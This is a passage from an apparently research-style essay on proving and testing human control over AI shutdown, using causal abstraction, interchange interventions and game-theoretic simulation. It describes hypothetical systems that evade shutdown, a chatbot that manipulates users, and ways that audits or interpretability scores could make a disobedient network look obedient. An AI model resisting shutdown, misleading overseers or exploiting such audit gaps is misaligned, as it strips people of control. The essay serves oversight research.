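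An approximate model can guarantee shutdown if its errors are small enough in every context. Suppose the distance between two states is at least 10 whenever they differ on S, and each kilowatt-hour of difference in electricity use adds 1 to the distance. If the worst error is 3, the coarse model may be wrong about electricity use but must be right about S. Full obedience in the coarse model therefore carries over to the fine system.

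Vigilance and caution are more sensitive to small errors, because each depends on which of two utilities is larger. Suppose a person never asks for shutdown, which is worth 0 to them in both models, and running the system is worth 0.01 to them in the coarse model and −0.01 in the fine one. The utilities differ by only 0.02 between the models, but the probability of vigilance is 1 in the coarse model and 0 in the fine one.

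### Errors along a chain

If an auditor simplifies a system in stages, the errors can add up. Suppose the fine and middle models differ by at most ε₁ after a request, and the middle and coarse models by at most ε₂. Express all three distributions in the coarse model's variables, and call them P₁, P₂ and P₃, from fine to coarse. Writing TV for total variation distance, the triangle inequality gives

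TV(P₁, P₃) ≤ TV(P₁, P₂) + TV(P₂, P₃) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂.

Coarsening P₁ and P₂ cannot increase the distance between them, because every event in the coarse model is also an event in the middle one. If the two stages have errors of 0.01 and 0.02, an event with probability 1 in the coarse model has probability at least 0.97 in the fine system. With ten stages that each have an error of 0.01, the lower bound falls to 0.9. The actual loss equals the sum of the errors if each stage leaves out failures in different contexts, and is smaller if the failures overlap.

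With other distance measures, the errors may not simply add. Beckers and colleagues show that if a modeler approximates the fine model and then abstracts it exactly, the final error can be k times the original error, where k measures how much τ magnifies differences. For instance, a model may predict that a system stops after 59 seconds when it takes 61. If S records whether the system stopped within a minute, this two-second error becomes the largest possible error in S.

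### Why obedience requires probability 1

Obedience requires a probability of 1, so a bound of 1 − ε is not enough, however small ε is. Carey and Everitt defend this strict requirement with their theorem on non-obstruction. They write that under any weaker requirement, nothing would guarantee that the human is in proper control, because even occasional disobedience in situations that do not normally arise leaves possible worlds where the human is harmed.

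Suppose a system fails to shut down when asked with probability ε, and a person comes to want it off in every situation. This person always requests shutdown, so they are vigilant. If each failure lowers their utility by K, their expected utility is −εK, whereas shutdown would give 0. The system is therefore obstructive for every ε above 0. With ε = 0.001 and K = 10,000, their expected utility is −10.

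This is a good reason to want probability 1, but testing can't establish it. If a system obeys 3,000 independent requests in a row, an auditor can rule out failure rates above about 0.001 with 95% confidence, but cannot rule out a rate of one in a million. A more practical requirement would limit both ε and the loss from any single failure. If ε is at most 0.001 and no failure can cause a loss greater than 100, the human's expected loss from ignored requests is at most 0.1. The limit on losses has to come from outside the shutdown mechanism, for example from restricting what the system can reach. Carey and Everitt leave open the question of when existing methods ensure vigilance or caution closely enough to be safe in practice, and the same question arises for obedience.

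### Learning the coarsening map from data

So far the modeler has chosen τ, but researchers also estimate it from data. D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle*, do this without knowing either causal model or carrying out any interventions. They need only samples from both levels and some knowledge of which fine variables belong to which coarse one, such as which brain regions lie in which lobe. They solve the problem for linear maps and normally distributed variables.

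The best-fitting map may not be the true one. If the variables have a mean of zero, reversing the sign of the whole map gives an equally good fit. For example, if the coarse variable is a system's activity relative to its average, the reversed map represents unusually low activity as unusually high, so a system that slows down when asked would seem to speed up. Someone could distinguish the two maps by asking the system to stop, but not from records of its ordinary operation. D'Acunto and colleagues acknowledge that a learned map is certain to predict the effects of interventions correctly only if it is the true one.

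### Swapping activations in a neural network

Interventions are much easier in a neural network, where researchers can read and change every internal value. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, use causal abstraction as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's internal workings as an understandable algorithm. Their main tool is the interchange intervention. Suppose the proposed algorithm has an internal variable H for whether the user asked the system to stop, and sets S = H. Researchers can test this algorithm as follows.

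1. Run the network on a source input that asks it to stop, and record the activations (internal values) that supposedly represent H.
2. Run it on a base input that asks it to carry on, but replace those activations with the recorded ones.
3. Make the same replacement in the algorithm, so that H=0 and therefore S=0.
4. Check whether the network's output is also to stop.

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says that researchers studying large networks look for approximate abstractions, and that this proportion is one way to measure the fit. The proportion is an average over interventions, so it has the weakness described above. If only 1% of the swaps insert a request to stop, a network can get all of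 those wrong and still score 0.99.

A concept such as H may be spread across many neurons that also represent other things. Researchers therefore often transform the activations with a reversible function called an alignment map, swap some of the transformed values, and transform the result back. Distributed alignment search trains this map to make the network match the algorithm as often as possible. Most studies allow only linear maps, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them to be linear.

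### When the map can be arbitrarily complex

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit, any algorithm is an abstraction of any neural network under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
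- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network already gives the correct output for every input.

The match covers all swaps of values that the network produces for some input, as in Lorenz and Tull's interchange abstraction. The proof relies on each layer's activations identifying the input. The alignment map can therefore compute the algorithm's values from that input, whatever the network does, and store them where the algorithm's variables are supposed to be. A swap creates combinations of values that no input produces. The map can translate these into any unused activations, including ones that lead to the output the algorithm requires.

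Sutter and colleagues trained such maps for several networks, including some that could not do their task. In one task, the network had to decide whether two pairs of vectors matched, meaning that both pairs contained equal vectors or both contained unequal ones. For a trained network, linear maps fitted two of the proposed algorithms much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, but non-linear maps fitted them almost perfectly in every layer. For a network with random weights, the most complex map still achieved an accuracy above 80%. Accuracy for a third algorithm stayed near 50% with every type of map, which the researchers attribute to the maps not being powerful enough.

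They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models read a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other, and had to name the recipient. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned to do this. With non-linear maps, however, randomly initialised models of every size matched the proposed algorithm in 100% of swaps. The largest model began to master the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage, including before training began.

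For control, the experiments are more worrying than the theorem, because the theorem assumes that the network already gives the right outputs. If a network keeps running when a user asks it to stop, a complex map could still translate each swapped request into activations that make it stop. The network would then match the obedient algorithm S = H in nearly every swap. Without a swap, the map plays no part and the network keeps running. A developer who reported only swap accuracy could therefore present S = H as a coarse model of a network that ignores requests to stop.

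### Limits on the map and tests on new inputs

A simple safeguard is to test the network on real requests without any swaps. An auditor can do this without a learned map, by reading H from the user's message and S from the processes still running. But the test doesn't show why the network stops. In the earlier example, a machine switches off every evening, when its operator also presses a disconnected button. If all the recorded inputs follow this pattern, a network that follows the clock gives the same outputs as one that follows the button. Under the theorem's other assumptions, a perfect map then exists for either explanation.

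Restricting the map to linear functions removes much of this freedom. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model's own performance did, and was nearly perfect only after full training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but write that they "cannot make this intuition formal". Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network itself. There is evidence that networks represent some concepts non-linearly, such as the days of the week in a circle, so a linear map could miss a mechanism that does make a system obey. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to expect linear representations. Otherwise they recommend a trade-off between accuracy and complexity, but they know of no principled rule for choosing it.

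An auditor could also fit the same type of map to a randomly initialised copy of the network. If the copy scores as well as the trained network, the score is no evidence that training produced the proposed mechanism.

Tests on new inputs are useful if the inputs are different enough. The maps in the main experiments performed well on test examples held out from training. But when Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on a completely different set, accuracy was low. An auditor could train the map on shutdown requests in some wordings and languages and test it on others. The new inputs should also separate the request from whatever usually accompanies it. For the evening machine, that means pressing the button at noon.

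## Proving that humans can force a shutdown from a coarse world model

Testing cannot establish that a system always obeys, so some researchers want to prove it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

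A proof that humans can force a shutdown applies to the model, and any practical model leaves things out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a coarser model can make a proof easier to find but may make the predictions less accurate. They also state that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001 and one step per second, this lower bound is about 0.70 after an hour. But the limit ε has to hold whatever the AI system does, which is a strong assumption if the system can bring about situations that the model describes badly.

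### Work on world models in 2025 and 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has a £59 million programme to build tools for such proofs, according to its web page *Safeguarded AI*. The programme has changed course twice. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning because Dalrymple, then the programme's director, expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the same abilities soon. The revised plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), moves the £18 million meant for that work to software tools for modelling and proof. ARIA has also dropped a planned second round of projects on computer-controlled physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects instead.

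World models that cover people as well as machines therefore seem some way off. Ammann says that before the programme ends in late 2027, it aims to deliver a common language for combining discrete, continuous and random processes in one model. The programme's first proofs will probably concern software and computer hardware.

### What a control specification can refer to

A specification can refer only to what the world model contains, so Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to be detailed enough to express the specification. This requirement is too weak for control. A model of a robot with only two states, "running" and "off", is detailed enough to express the claim that a person can force the robot off. But whether that claim is true may depend on where the plug is, which the model omits.

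The wording of the specification matters too. Compare two claims:

- Whenever someone pulls the plug, the robot goes off.
- Someone can pull the plug and so turn the robot off.

A robot that has locked itself in a room satisfies the claim that it shuts down whenever somebody pulls its plug, because nobody ever does, even though people cannot force it to shut down. Dalrymple and colleagues list AI hardware with a provable remote kill switch among the goals that need no complex specification. A proof that the switch cuts the power whenever somebody operates it would be very useful, but it would not show that people can get to the switch, which control also requires.

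### Every path and some path

The theory of when such claims still hold after coarsening comes from computer science, where researchers use transition systems to verify programs. A transition system is a set of states with arrows from each state to those that can follow it, and a path is a sequence of states connected by arrows. A coarse state simulates a fine state if the two agree on the facts of interest and each arrow from the fine state has a matching arrow from the coarse state, whose endpoint simulates the fine arrow's endpoint. Every path in the fine system then has a matching path in the coarse system.

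Any claim that holds for every path in the coarse system therefore holds for every path in the fine one. If no coarse path takes the robot into the kitchen, no fine path does. But a coarse path may have no matching fine path. As de Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan explain in *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games* (2004), modelers usually draw an arrow from one coarse state to another if at least one fine state in the first has an arrow to a fine state in the second. The coarse system can then have an arrow from "running" to "off" even though the robot cannot reach "off" from some of the fine states in "running".

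Control combines the two kinds of claim, because the person must have some strategy that works against every choice the robot could make. A strategy is a rule for choosing an action at each point, and it works if the robot reaches "off" on every path consistent with it. A single path to "off" is not enough, because it may need the robot's cooperation.

### Alternating simulation

*Alternating Refinement Relations* (Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, 1998) extends simulation to systems in which several agents choose. For a human and an AI system, if a fine state and a coarse state agree on the facts of interest, a four-step test then determines whether the states match.

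1. Take any move that the human can make in the coarse state.
2. Find a human move in the fine state to match it.
3. Take any response that the AI system can make in the fine state.
4. Find an AI response in the coarse state that leads to a matching pair of states, to which the same test applies again.

If steps 2 and 4 always succeed, the human can bring about in the fine model whatever they can bring about in the coarse one. Alur and colleagues prove that, for finite systems, these steps always succeed exactly when every claim of a certain class that is true in the coarse model is also true in the fine one. The class contains claims about what the human can force, including nested claims, as long as every strategy in the claim belongs to the human. A computer can run the test in time polynomial in the size of the two models.

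A coarse model is therefore sound for control if each coarse state includes only human options that are available in every fine state it stands for, and includes every AI option that is available in any of them. The model may leave out some human options and include extra AI options. Accidents and other chance events count as AI options here, because the human's strategy has to work however they turn out. *Characterising Probabilistic Alternating Simulation for Concurrent Games* (2019) studies a version of this rule for models that assign probabilities to chance events.

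The rule conflicts with a natural reading of the guaranteed-safe proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover all relevant effects of the AI system and its environment and, where feasible, to have them "conservatively overapproximated". ARIA's *Funded projects* also gives its theory teams the goal of modelling application domains in a way that will "soundly over approximate" them. This is safe for a specification that forbids harm, because extra possibilities only make the proof harder. But people are part of the environment, and a model that gives them extra options makes it easier to prove that they are in control.

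Their treatment of human behavior does not resolve the conflict. They suggest that the model could list a set of possible behaviors for each person, and that the verifier should check the specification for every one. This works for the claim that the robot turns off whenever someone pulls the plug, but not for the claim that someone can turn it off, because the listed behaviors would include never trying. The second claim requires one behavior that works and that the person can actually carry out.

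The rule also depends on who counts as the human. Alur and colleagues show that a coarse model can be sound for a group without being sound for its members. Suppose shutdown takes votes from two of three reviewers, but only one vote is needed in the coarse model. In both models, the three reviewers together can force a stop or let the system run, so the coarse model is sound for the committee. It is unsound for a single reviewer, who can force a stop only in the coarse model.

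### A plug in reach or out of reach

Suppose a robot on wheels runs on mains power. In each round, the person acts first and the robot second. The fine model has three states.

- In reach: if the person pulls the plug, the robot goes off. If the person waits, the robot can stay or roll into a room that the person cannot enter.
- Out of reach: the person can only wait, and the robot can stay there or come back.
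- Off: the robot stays off.

A modeler merges the first two states into "running". Pulling the plug works in one of them, so the modeler follows the usual construction and draws an arrow from "running" to "off", labelled as a human move. The verifier then proves that the person can always turn a running robot off, which is false when the plug is out of reach.

The four-step test detects the mistake. When the coarse move is "pull" and the fine state is "out of reach", the person can only wait, and the robot can respond by staying where it is. The robot is then still running in the fine model but off in the coarse one, so step 4 fails. In terms of the rule, the modeler has given the person an option in the coarse state that they do not have in every fine state it stands for.

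The modeler removes "pull" from the merged state to make the model sound. The verifier now finds no strategy. This result doesn't settle whether the person has control, because a sound model may omit options the person has.

The way forward is to use the failed proof to decide which detail to add, a method known as counterexample-guided refinement.

1. The verifier reports why the proof failed. In the coarse model the person can only wait, and the robot keeps running.
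2. The modeler compares this counterexample with the fine model. It is real if the plug is out of reach, but not if the plug is in reach, because the person could then pull it.
3. The modeler splits "running" into two states according to the detail that made the difference.
4. The verifier tries again with the new model.

| Coarse model | Can the person turn off a running robot? | Is the answer right? |
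|---|---|---|
| "Running", with "pull" included | yes | not when the plug is out of reach |
| "Running", with "pull" left out | not proved | sound but inconclusive |
| "Running" split by whether the plug is in reach | yes in reach, no out of reach | yes |

Refinement is attractive because it adds only details that a failed proof has shown to matter. If a robot's situation has 30 yes-or-no features, a model with all of them has more than a billion states, but answering this question required only one of those features. However, the modeler has to check each counterexample against something more detailed than the coarse model. If nobody has recorded that plugs can be out of reach, the false proof in the first row succeeds at once, and no counterexample reveals that the model needs refining.

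### Control now and control later

In the split model, a person with the plug in reach can turn the robot off now. A stronger specification would require that they can do so at every later time, whatever has happened in between. The robot doesn't meet this specification, because it may roll away if the person waits. Bolting the robot to the floor prevents this, and the verifier can then prove that the robot meets the stronger specification.

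The rule on human and AI options is not enough for this stronger claim. It permits a coarse model to leave out the person's option to wait, because doing so only removes a human option. But in that model the person always pulls the plug in the first round, so the robot never has a chance to roll away, and the verifier "proves" that the person has control at every point. The proof fails for the unbolted robot because the person, though free not to wait, can lose control by waiting.

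The theorem by Alur and colleagues does not apply here because the claim begins with "on every path", which also covers people who use no strategy. De Alfaro and colleagues handle such claims by giving each player two lists of moves. A must move is available in every fine state that the coarse state stands for, while a may move is available in at least one. To prove that the person can force a shutdown, the verifier allows the person only must moves but allows the robot all of its may moves. To prove that something holds on every path, it allows both players all of their may moves, including waiting.

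With these lists, the verifier can return "true", "false" or "unknown", and a "true" or "false" remains correct in every more detailed version of the model. For the merged state "running", it returns "unknown", because pulling the plug is a may move but not a must move. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that "true" and "false" results carry over in this way for games in which the players take turns, and say that their ideas do not apply directly when players move at the same time. *CEGAR for Qualitative Analysis of Probabilistic Systems* (2014) instead imposes the requirements of ordinary and alternating simulation together at each step, and gives an example showing that checking the two relations separately is not enough.

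In both frameworks, a strategy can depend on details that the person may not know. Alur and colleagues define a strategy as a function of the full history of states. Suppose the robot has two identical cables, only one of them live, and rolls away if someone pulls the wrong one. Pulling the live cable formally counts as a strategy for shutting it down, but a person who cannot tell the cables apart succeeds only half the time. A modeler can exclude such strategies by counting a human move only if the same physical action works in all the states that look alike to the person.

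### Strategies and interventions

Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, connect the two approaches by turning a causal model into a game. They assign some variables to agents and treat each agent's choice as an intervention on its variable. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, they link whether a group was an actual cause of an outcome to whether it had a strategy to prevent that outcome if everyone else acted as the causal model prescribes. For control, the human needs a strategy that works whatever the AI system does, not only when the system acts as the model prescribes.

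Their example shows that a person can have control over an outcome that their action did not cause. A distracted driver keeps going towards an obstacle, a detector sends a signal, and a driving assistant brakes. The signal and the braking are causes of the car avoiding a collision, and the driver's action is not. But in their equations the car hits an obstacle only if the driver and the assistant both keep going, so the driver could have prevented a collision by braking, whatever the assistant did.

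Strategies capture three things that a single intervention on H does not. The first is whether the person can take the action, since a strategy in a game can use only the moves available to the player. But if H=0 means that the plug comes out of the wall, do(H=0) turns the robot off even when the plug is out of the person's reach, because the intervention overrides whatever kept them from reaching it.

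Strategies also allow a choice among actions and a second attempt. Someone can press a button and then, if nothing happens, pull the plug. For the chatbot with a working button and a broken microphone, the transfer result for causal models requires every permitted way of asking to work. A strategy needs only one that works, but the person has to know which one it is.

Finally, a causal model describes one policy, while a game covers everything the AI system could do. Suppose that under its present policy the robot never rolls away. Pulling the plug then works in every round, so the robot correctly counts as obedient in a causal model. In the game, the robot still has the option to roll away, so shutdown isn't guaranteed. The causal result describes today's robot more accurately, but the game result also holds after an update that changes the policy. The game's stricter test may be hard for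 any capable robot to pass without physical restraints such as the bolts.

Conversely, a game treats the person's request as a free choice, so it does not represent what the person would actually do. People misled by the manipulate-and-obey chatbot still have a strategy for shutdown at every point, since a request would stop it, so their control counts as intact in the game. The causal model can show their loss of vigilance because it has an equation for the request that the chatbot's behavior can affect.

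The two can be combined. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) describes causal games, which support interventions and counterfactuals but leave each agent's decisions open until the agent chooses. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a safety specification to include counterfactual questions. A specification for the robot could then require both that the person can always reach the plug and that the robot does not mislead them about when to pull it. For a proof of both to carry over from a coarse model, the modeler would have to follow the rule on human and AI options and also preserve the information the person acts on. Alternating simulation does not require preserving that information.

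## Which model's verdict should count

A proof or an abstraction theorem transfers a result from one model to another. But two accurate models can yield different verdicts, as they do for the outvoted reviewer and the chatbot that keeps an archive. Researchers have offered five answers to the question of which verdict should count, mostly in work on causation in general rather than on control of AI systems.

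### Verdicts relative to a model

One answer is that differing verdicts don't need to be resolved. According to Halpern and Hitchcock, Halpern and Pearl stress that causality is relative to a model. Halpern and Hitchcock add that the choice of variables is partly subjective. Once a modeler has chosen the variables, however, the world determines which equations correctly describe the effects of interventions. Asked for the cause of a serious car accident, a traffic engineer may name the design of the road, an educator the driver's poor training, a sociologist the pub near the highway, and a psychologist the driver's recent breakup. Halpern and Hitchcock consider all four answers reasonable, and a suitable choice of variables gives each of them.

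This works well for the committee and its first reviewer, whose verdicts differ because they concern different variables.

Halpern and Hitchcock also limit the claim to actual causation, and they deny that causation itself must therefore be completely subjective. To say that a system is obedient is to make a claim about what an intervention does. Once the modeler has fixed what counts as a request, what counts as shutdown and when to check, whether the system is obedient is a matter of fact. For vigilance, the modeler must also choose the parents of H.

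Knowing that the verdict depends on the model is little help to a regulator who has to approve or reject a system, and a developer who wants a favorable verdict can choose the narrower outcome variable. Halpern and Hitchcock write that a lawyer who blames an accident on faulty brakes has to justify the model behind that claim, and the opposing lawyer has to know what counts as a legitimate attack on it. They admit that rankings of normality make this harder, since a modeler can defeat any claim of actual causation by ranking the actual world as more normal than every alternative.

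Research on how people judge normality limits this freedom somewhat. In one experiment, a department allowed administrative assistants to take pens but prohibited professors from doing so, and people were more inclined to treat a professor's taking a pen as a cause than an assistant's. A developer's published shutdown procedure could serve as a similar norm, because it specifies in advance which requests the system should obey.

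### Rules for an acceptable model

Another answer is that some models are unfit and their verdicts don't count. Halpern and Hitchcock give several rules, each based on a way that badly chosen variables produce misleading or inconsistent equations.

- **A variable needs enough values.** If a stuck door opens only when someone pushes it hard, two values are enough to describe the push. If any push also sets off an alarm, the modeler needs three: no push, a normal push and a hard one. A chatbot that logs every request but stops only for the button needs separate values for the same reason.
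- **Different variables must not be logically related.** A model should not have one variable for whether Martha says "hello" and another for whether she says it loudly, because nobody can make her say it loudly without saying it. A model of the chatbot with a subagent should therefore not include both "the main process is running" and "some program is running".
- **The values of one variable must exclude each other.** A log whose "stopped by" field allows only "human" or "monitor" breaks this rule, because both can order a stop at the same time.
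- **A variable's values must not presuppose the event in question.** If the only options are that Jones dies just before his 80th birthday or lives on, the model cannot show the effect of his never having been born. A variable that can only be "still running" or "shut down" likewise cannot show the effect of never starting the system.
- **States at different times need different variables.** A careless camper will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and if he goes, he will start one. With C for camping and a single variable F for fire, the equations are C = 1 − F and F = C, which have no solution. Separate variables for May and June solve the problem.

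Under the rule about logical relations, a model of the committee can contain both the three votes and the majority decision H only if H is a separate event that could in principle differ from the count, such as the chair's announcement. If H is just the count, do(H=0) makes no sense when all three reviewers have voted to let the system run.

Two further rules concern interventions. Dong credits Woodward and others with the requirement that interventions on a variable be well-defined with respect to the effect under study. This rules out H for the chatbot with a broken microphone. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) write that a causal model assumes a specified procedure for measuring and setting each variable. Such a procedure would be hard to specify for a node representing humanity's decision.

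Kenton and colleagues also show how much can depend on where a modeler draws a system's boundary. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse on ice ends up on the side it chooses with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left. If somebody swaps the two probabilities for the cheese and the mouse learns of it, the mouse will choose left instead, so it counts as an agent.

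A thermostat is not an agent by this test, because it behaves the same way even if someone rewires the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, when a system has learned a policy by reinforcement and the policy no longer changes, a model of the system usually contains an agent if it includes the training process, but not if it covers only the system after training.

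In the shutdown case, D1 and D2 may therefore count as an agent's decisions only in the wider model. This doesn't affect obedience, because its definition takes the policy as given, but conclusions about the system's incentives depend on where we draw the model's boundary.

The rules exclude some bad models but often allow several others. In a puzzle that Halpern and Hitchcock discuss, an engineer throws a switch that sends a train down the left track instead of the right, and the tracks rejoin before the station. In a model with a variable only for the switch, throwing it did not cause the train's arrival, since the train would have arrived anyway. If the modeler adds variables for whether each track is blocked, throwing the switch can count as a cause, because the train would not have arrived if it had been sent down a blocked right track. Considering normality can reverse this result.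 Halpern and Hitchcock say that such rules will not usually single out one set of variables. The rules do not settle the choice between the committee's decision and the first reviewer's vote, or between an outcome variable that includes a harmless archive and one that omits it.

### Every acceptable model, or at least one

If several acceptable models remain, a definition could require control in all of them or in at least one. The table applies both rules to the earlier cases. The property is vigilance in the last row and obedience in the others.

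| Case | The property holds if the modeler uses | It fails if the modeler uses |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with a harmless archive | the main process as the outcome | any running program as the outcome |
| System that stops after 30 seconds | one-minute steps | one-second steps |
| Working button, broken microphone | only a press as a request | a press or speech as a request |
| Majority vote of three reviewers | the committee's decision as H | the first reviewer's vote as H |
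| Operator who defers to an adviser 95% of the time | the final decision as H | the operator's own judgment as H |
| Person who inspects 1% of plans | what the person saw as a parent of H | the quality of the plan as a parent of H |

Every case fails the strict requirement and passes the lax one. No physical system can meet the strict requirement unless something limits how short the time steps can be. The lax one is almost impossible to fail, because a modeler can let H=0 mean that somebody cuts the power to the building, and almost any system running there then counts as obeying.

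Some philosophers apply the lax version to causation itself, and count X as a cause of Y if it is one relative to at least one set of variables. This use is more reasonable than it looks here, because X and Y stay the same while the other variables change. In each of the first five rows of the table, the two models differ in H, S or the time step, so their verdicts are answers to different questions. If the modeler keeps all three fixed and only adds variables, obedience holds in every model or in none, so the strict and lax versions agree.

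Acceptable models still differ on whether a person is vigilant. If vigilance is required in every acceptable model, a person who inspects 1% of plans would fail, which might encourage them to inspect more. But as shown earlier, they could also pass by inspecting none, as long as the modeler removes idle arguments.

### The level that makes the difference

A fourth answer is that each effect has one right level of description. In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it includes just enough detail to bring the effect about. If a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet tile, the proportional cause is that the tile is red. "Scarlet" is too specific, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson tile.

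List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, uses a related test, which he and Peter Menzies had set out in 2009. A person's mental state is a difference-making cause of an action if two statements are true:

1. Without that state, the person would not perform the action.
2. With that state, the person would also perform the action in other similar circumstances.

To apply the test to shutdown, imagine a machine that reads brain signals. A decision to stop the machine can occur as brain state n1 or n2. This time it occurred as n1, but n2 would have occurred if n1 had not.

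| Machine responds to | Possible cause | Would the machine have kept running without it? | Does the machine stop whenever it is present? | Makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 and n2 | the decision to stop | yes | yes | yes |
| n1 and n2 | n1 | no, because of n2 | yes | no |
| n1 only | the decision to stop | yes | no, not if it occurs as n2 | no |
| n1 only | n1 | yes | yes | yes |

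The right model has a variable for the decision if the machine responds to both states, and a variable for the brain state if the machine responds only to n1. The choice depends on how the machine works, so it is not subjective.

List asks whether an AI system can have free will, which he says requires intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. A system has causal control if its intentional states, such as goals and beliefs, are difference-making causes of its actions. For example, when he votes "yes" in a committee, his intention to vote "yes" explains why he raises his arm, while the exact state of his neurons is too fine-grained to explain it. On his account, an AI system can have causal control if its goals and representations sometimes explain its actions better than the states of its underlying algorithm do.

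This is an AI system's control over its own actions, which is distinct from people's control over the system but compatible with it. For the respect-and-obey chatbot, both the person's request and the chatbot's decision to stop make a difference to S.

List writes that giving people information and motivation usually influences them more effectively than acting on their brains directly. This may also apply less well to AI systems. Developers can set any activation in a neural network, so low-level states may be quite practical means of controlling it.

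The test also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the person would have let the machine run had n1 not occurred, then n1 makes a difference even when the machine responds to both states. The phrase "similar circumstances" leaves room for judgment. If 99% of decisions to stop occur as n1 and the machine ignores n2, a modeler who treats the n2 cases as too unusual to be similar will conclude that the decision makes the difference, even though one decision in a hundred fails to stop the machine.

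A bigger problem for a definition of control is that the proportionality test selects whichever human behavior the system responds to, and this may not be the behavior people would use when they want it to stop. The chatbot with a broken microphone shuts down when someone presses the button but not when someone asks it to. A modeler who therefore chose a button press as the human node would find the chatbot fully obedient. The chatbot that stops only for a secret code would also seem obedient if the modeler chose entering the code as the node.

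Making the variable broader does not help by itself. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, examines a requirement that causes exhaust the space of causal possibilities, and argues that it favors explanations at such a high level that they are nearly vacuous. She finds that balancing this requirement against stability, while keeping proportionality, also fails to recover the explanations that scientists actually give. In the shutdown case, one such vacuous variable is whether anything happens that is enough to stop the system, which covers the button, the plug and a flood in the server room. This variable always makes the difference to whether the system stops, but it cannot be used to tell whether humans control the system.

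### Which real actions count as an intervention

All of these answers assume that people know which real actions correspond to do(H=0). In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) argue that this is often unclear. In their opening dialogue, Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, and Sofia is sure that A causes B. She predicts that if he sets B to 5, the distribution of A will stay the same. On his first attempt, B still varies, so she tells him to try again. On the second, B is 5 but A has changed to 1, and she objects that he has intervened on A as well. On the third, the data match her prediction, and she says she was right.

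Sofia accepts an action as the intended intervention only when the result agrees with her model. Jørgensen and colleagues show that under this rule, every model that fits the ordinary data also passes every experiment. (Two of them also wrote the paper on collective agency discussed earlier.)

The rule is hard to avoid, because it follows from four conditions that each seem reasonable:

1. An action that produces exactly the distribution that the model predicts for an intervention counts as that intervention.
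2. An action does not count as two interventions for which the model predicts different distributions.
3. Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the modeler lists.
4. An action whose results show a dependence that the model's graph rules out does not count as an intervention.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, for actions that change the distribution, only the circular rule meets all four conditions. Suppose an action counts as intervention d. By condition 4, its results fit the graph, so the model predicts exactly those results for some intervention e, perhaps one on every variable at once. Condition 3 lets the modeler add e to the list, and condition 1 then makes the action count as e as well as d. By condition 2, the model must predict the same distribution for both. The action therefore counts as d only if its results match the prediction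 for d.

In the example of the machine that switches off every evening, the operator presses a disconnected button at that same time, so the records fit the model S = H perfectly. When an auditor presses the button at noon, the machine keeps running. Under the circular rule, the manufacturer can reply that the auditor must also have done something to keep it on, so the test was not do(H=0). The manufacturer could give the same reply to any failed test, so no test could refute the claim that the machine is obedient.

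Jørgensen and colleagues examine several rules that fail at least one of the conditions. The table applies three of these rules to the noon test.

| What counts as an intervention on H | Does the noon test refute S = H? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Any action that gives H the intended value and changes its distribution | yes | pressing the button and then restarting the machine would refute the model of a truly obedient one |
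| Only actions after which S still depends on H | no | it can expose a button that works half the time, but not one that never works |
| Only the simplest actions that give H the intended value | yes, if a press at noon is one of them | someone has to define "simplest" |

The middle row is a simplified version of a rule that allows only perfect interventions, which set a variable regardless of its parents. A disconnected button leaves no dependence between H and S, so under this rule the auditor counts as having set both. The rule is therefore a poor choice for shutdown tests, because it protects the worst system, the one with the disconnected button.

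Using the simplest action is closer to ordinary practice. In another example from Jørgensen and colleagues, someone wants to know how a week of smoking would affect their heart. A study whose participants also started exercising would not answer the question, because taking up smoking alone is simpler. But the answer can depend on how simplicity is measured. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a person who can go to any of six positions, three on the left with rewards of +1, −1 and +1, and three on the right with rewards of −1, +1 and −1. A model with a variable only for the side predicts a reward of +1 with probability 2/3 on the left. This prediction is correct if the simplest way to go left is to choose among the three positions at random. If the simplest way is the one with the fewest steps, the person always goes to the nearest position on the left, where the reward is −1.

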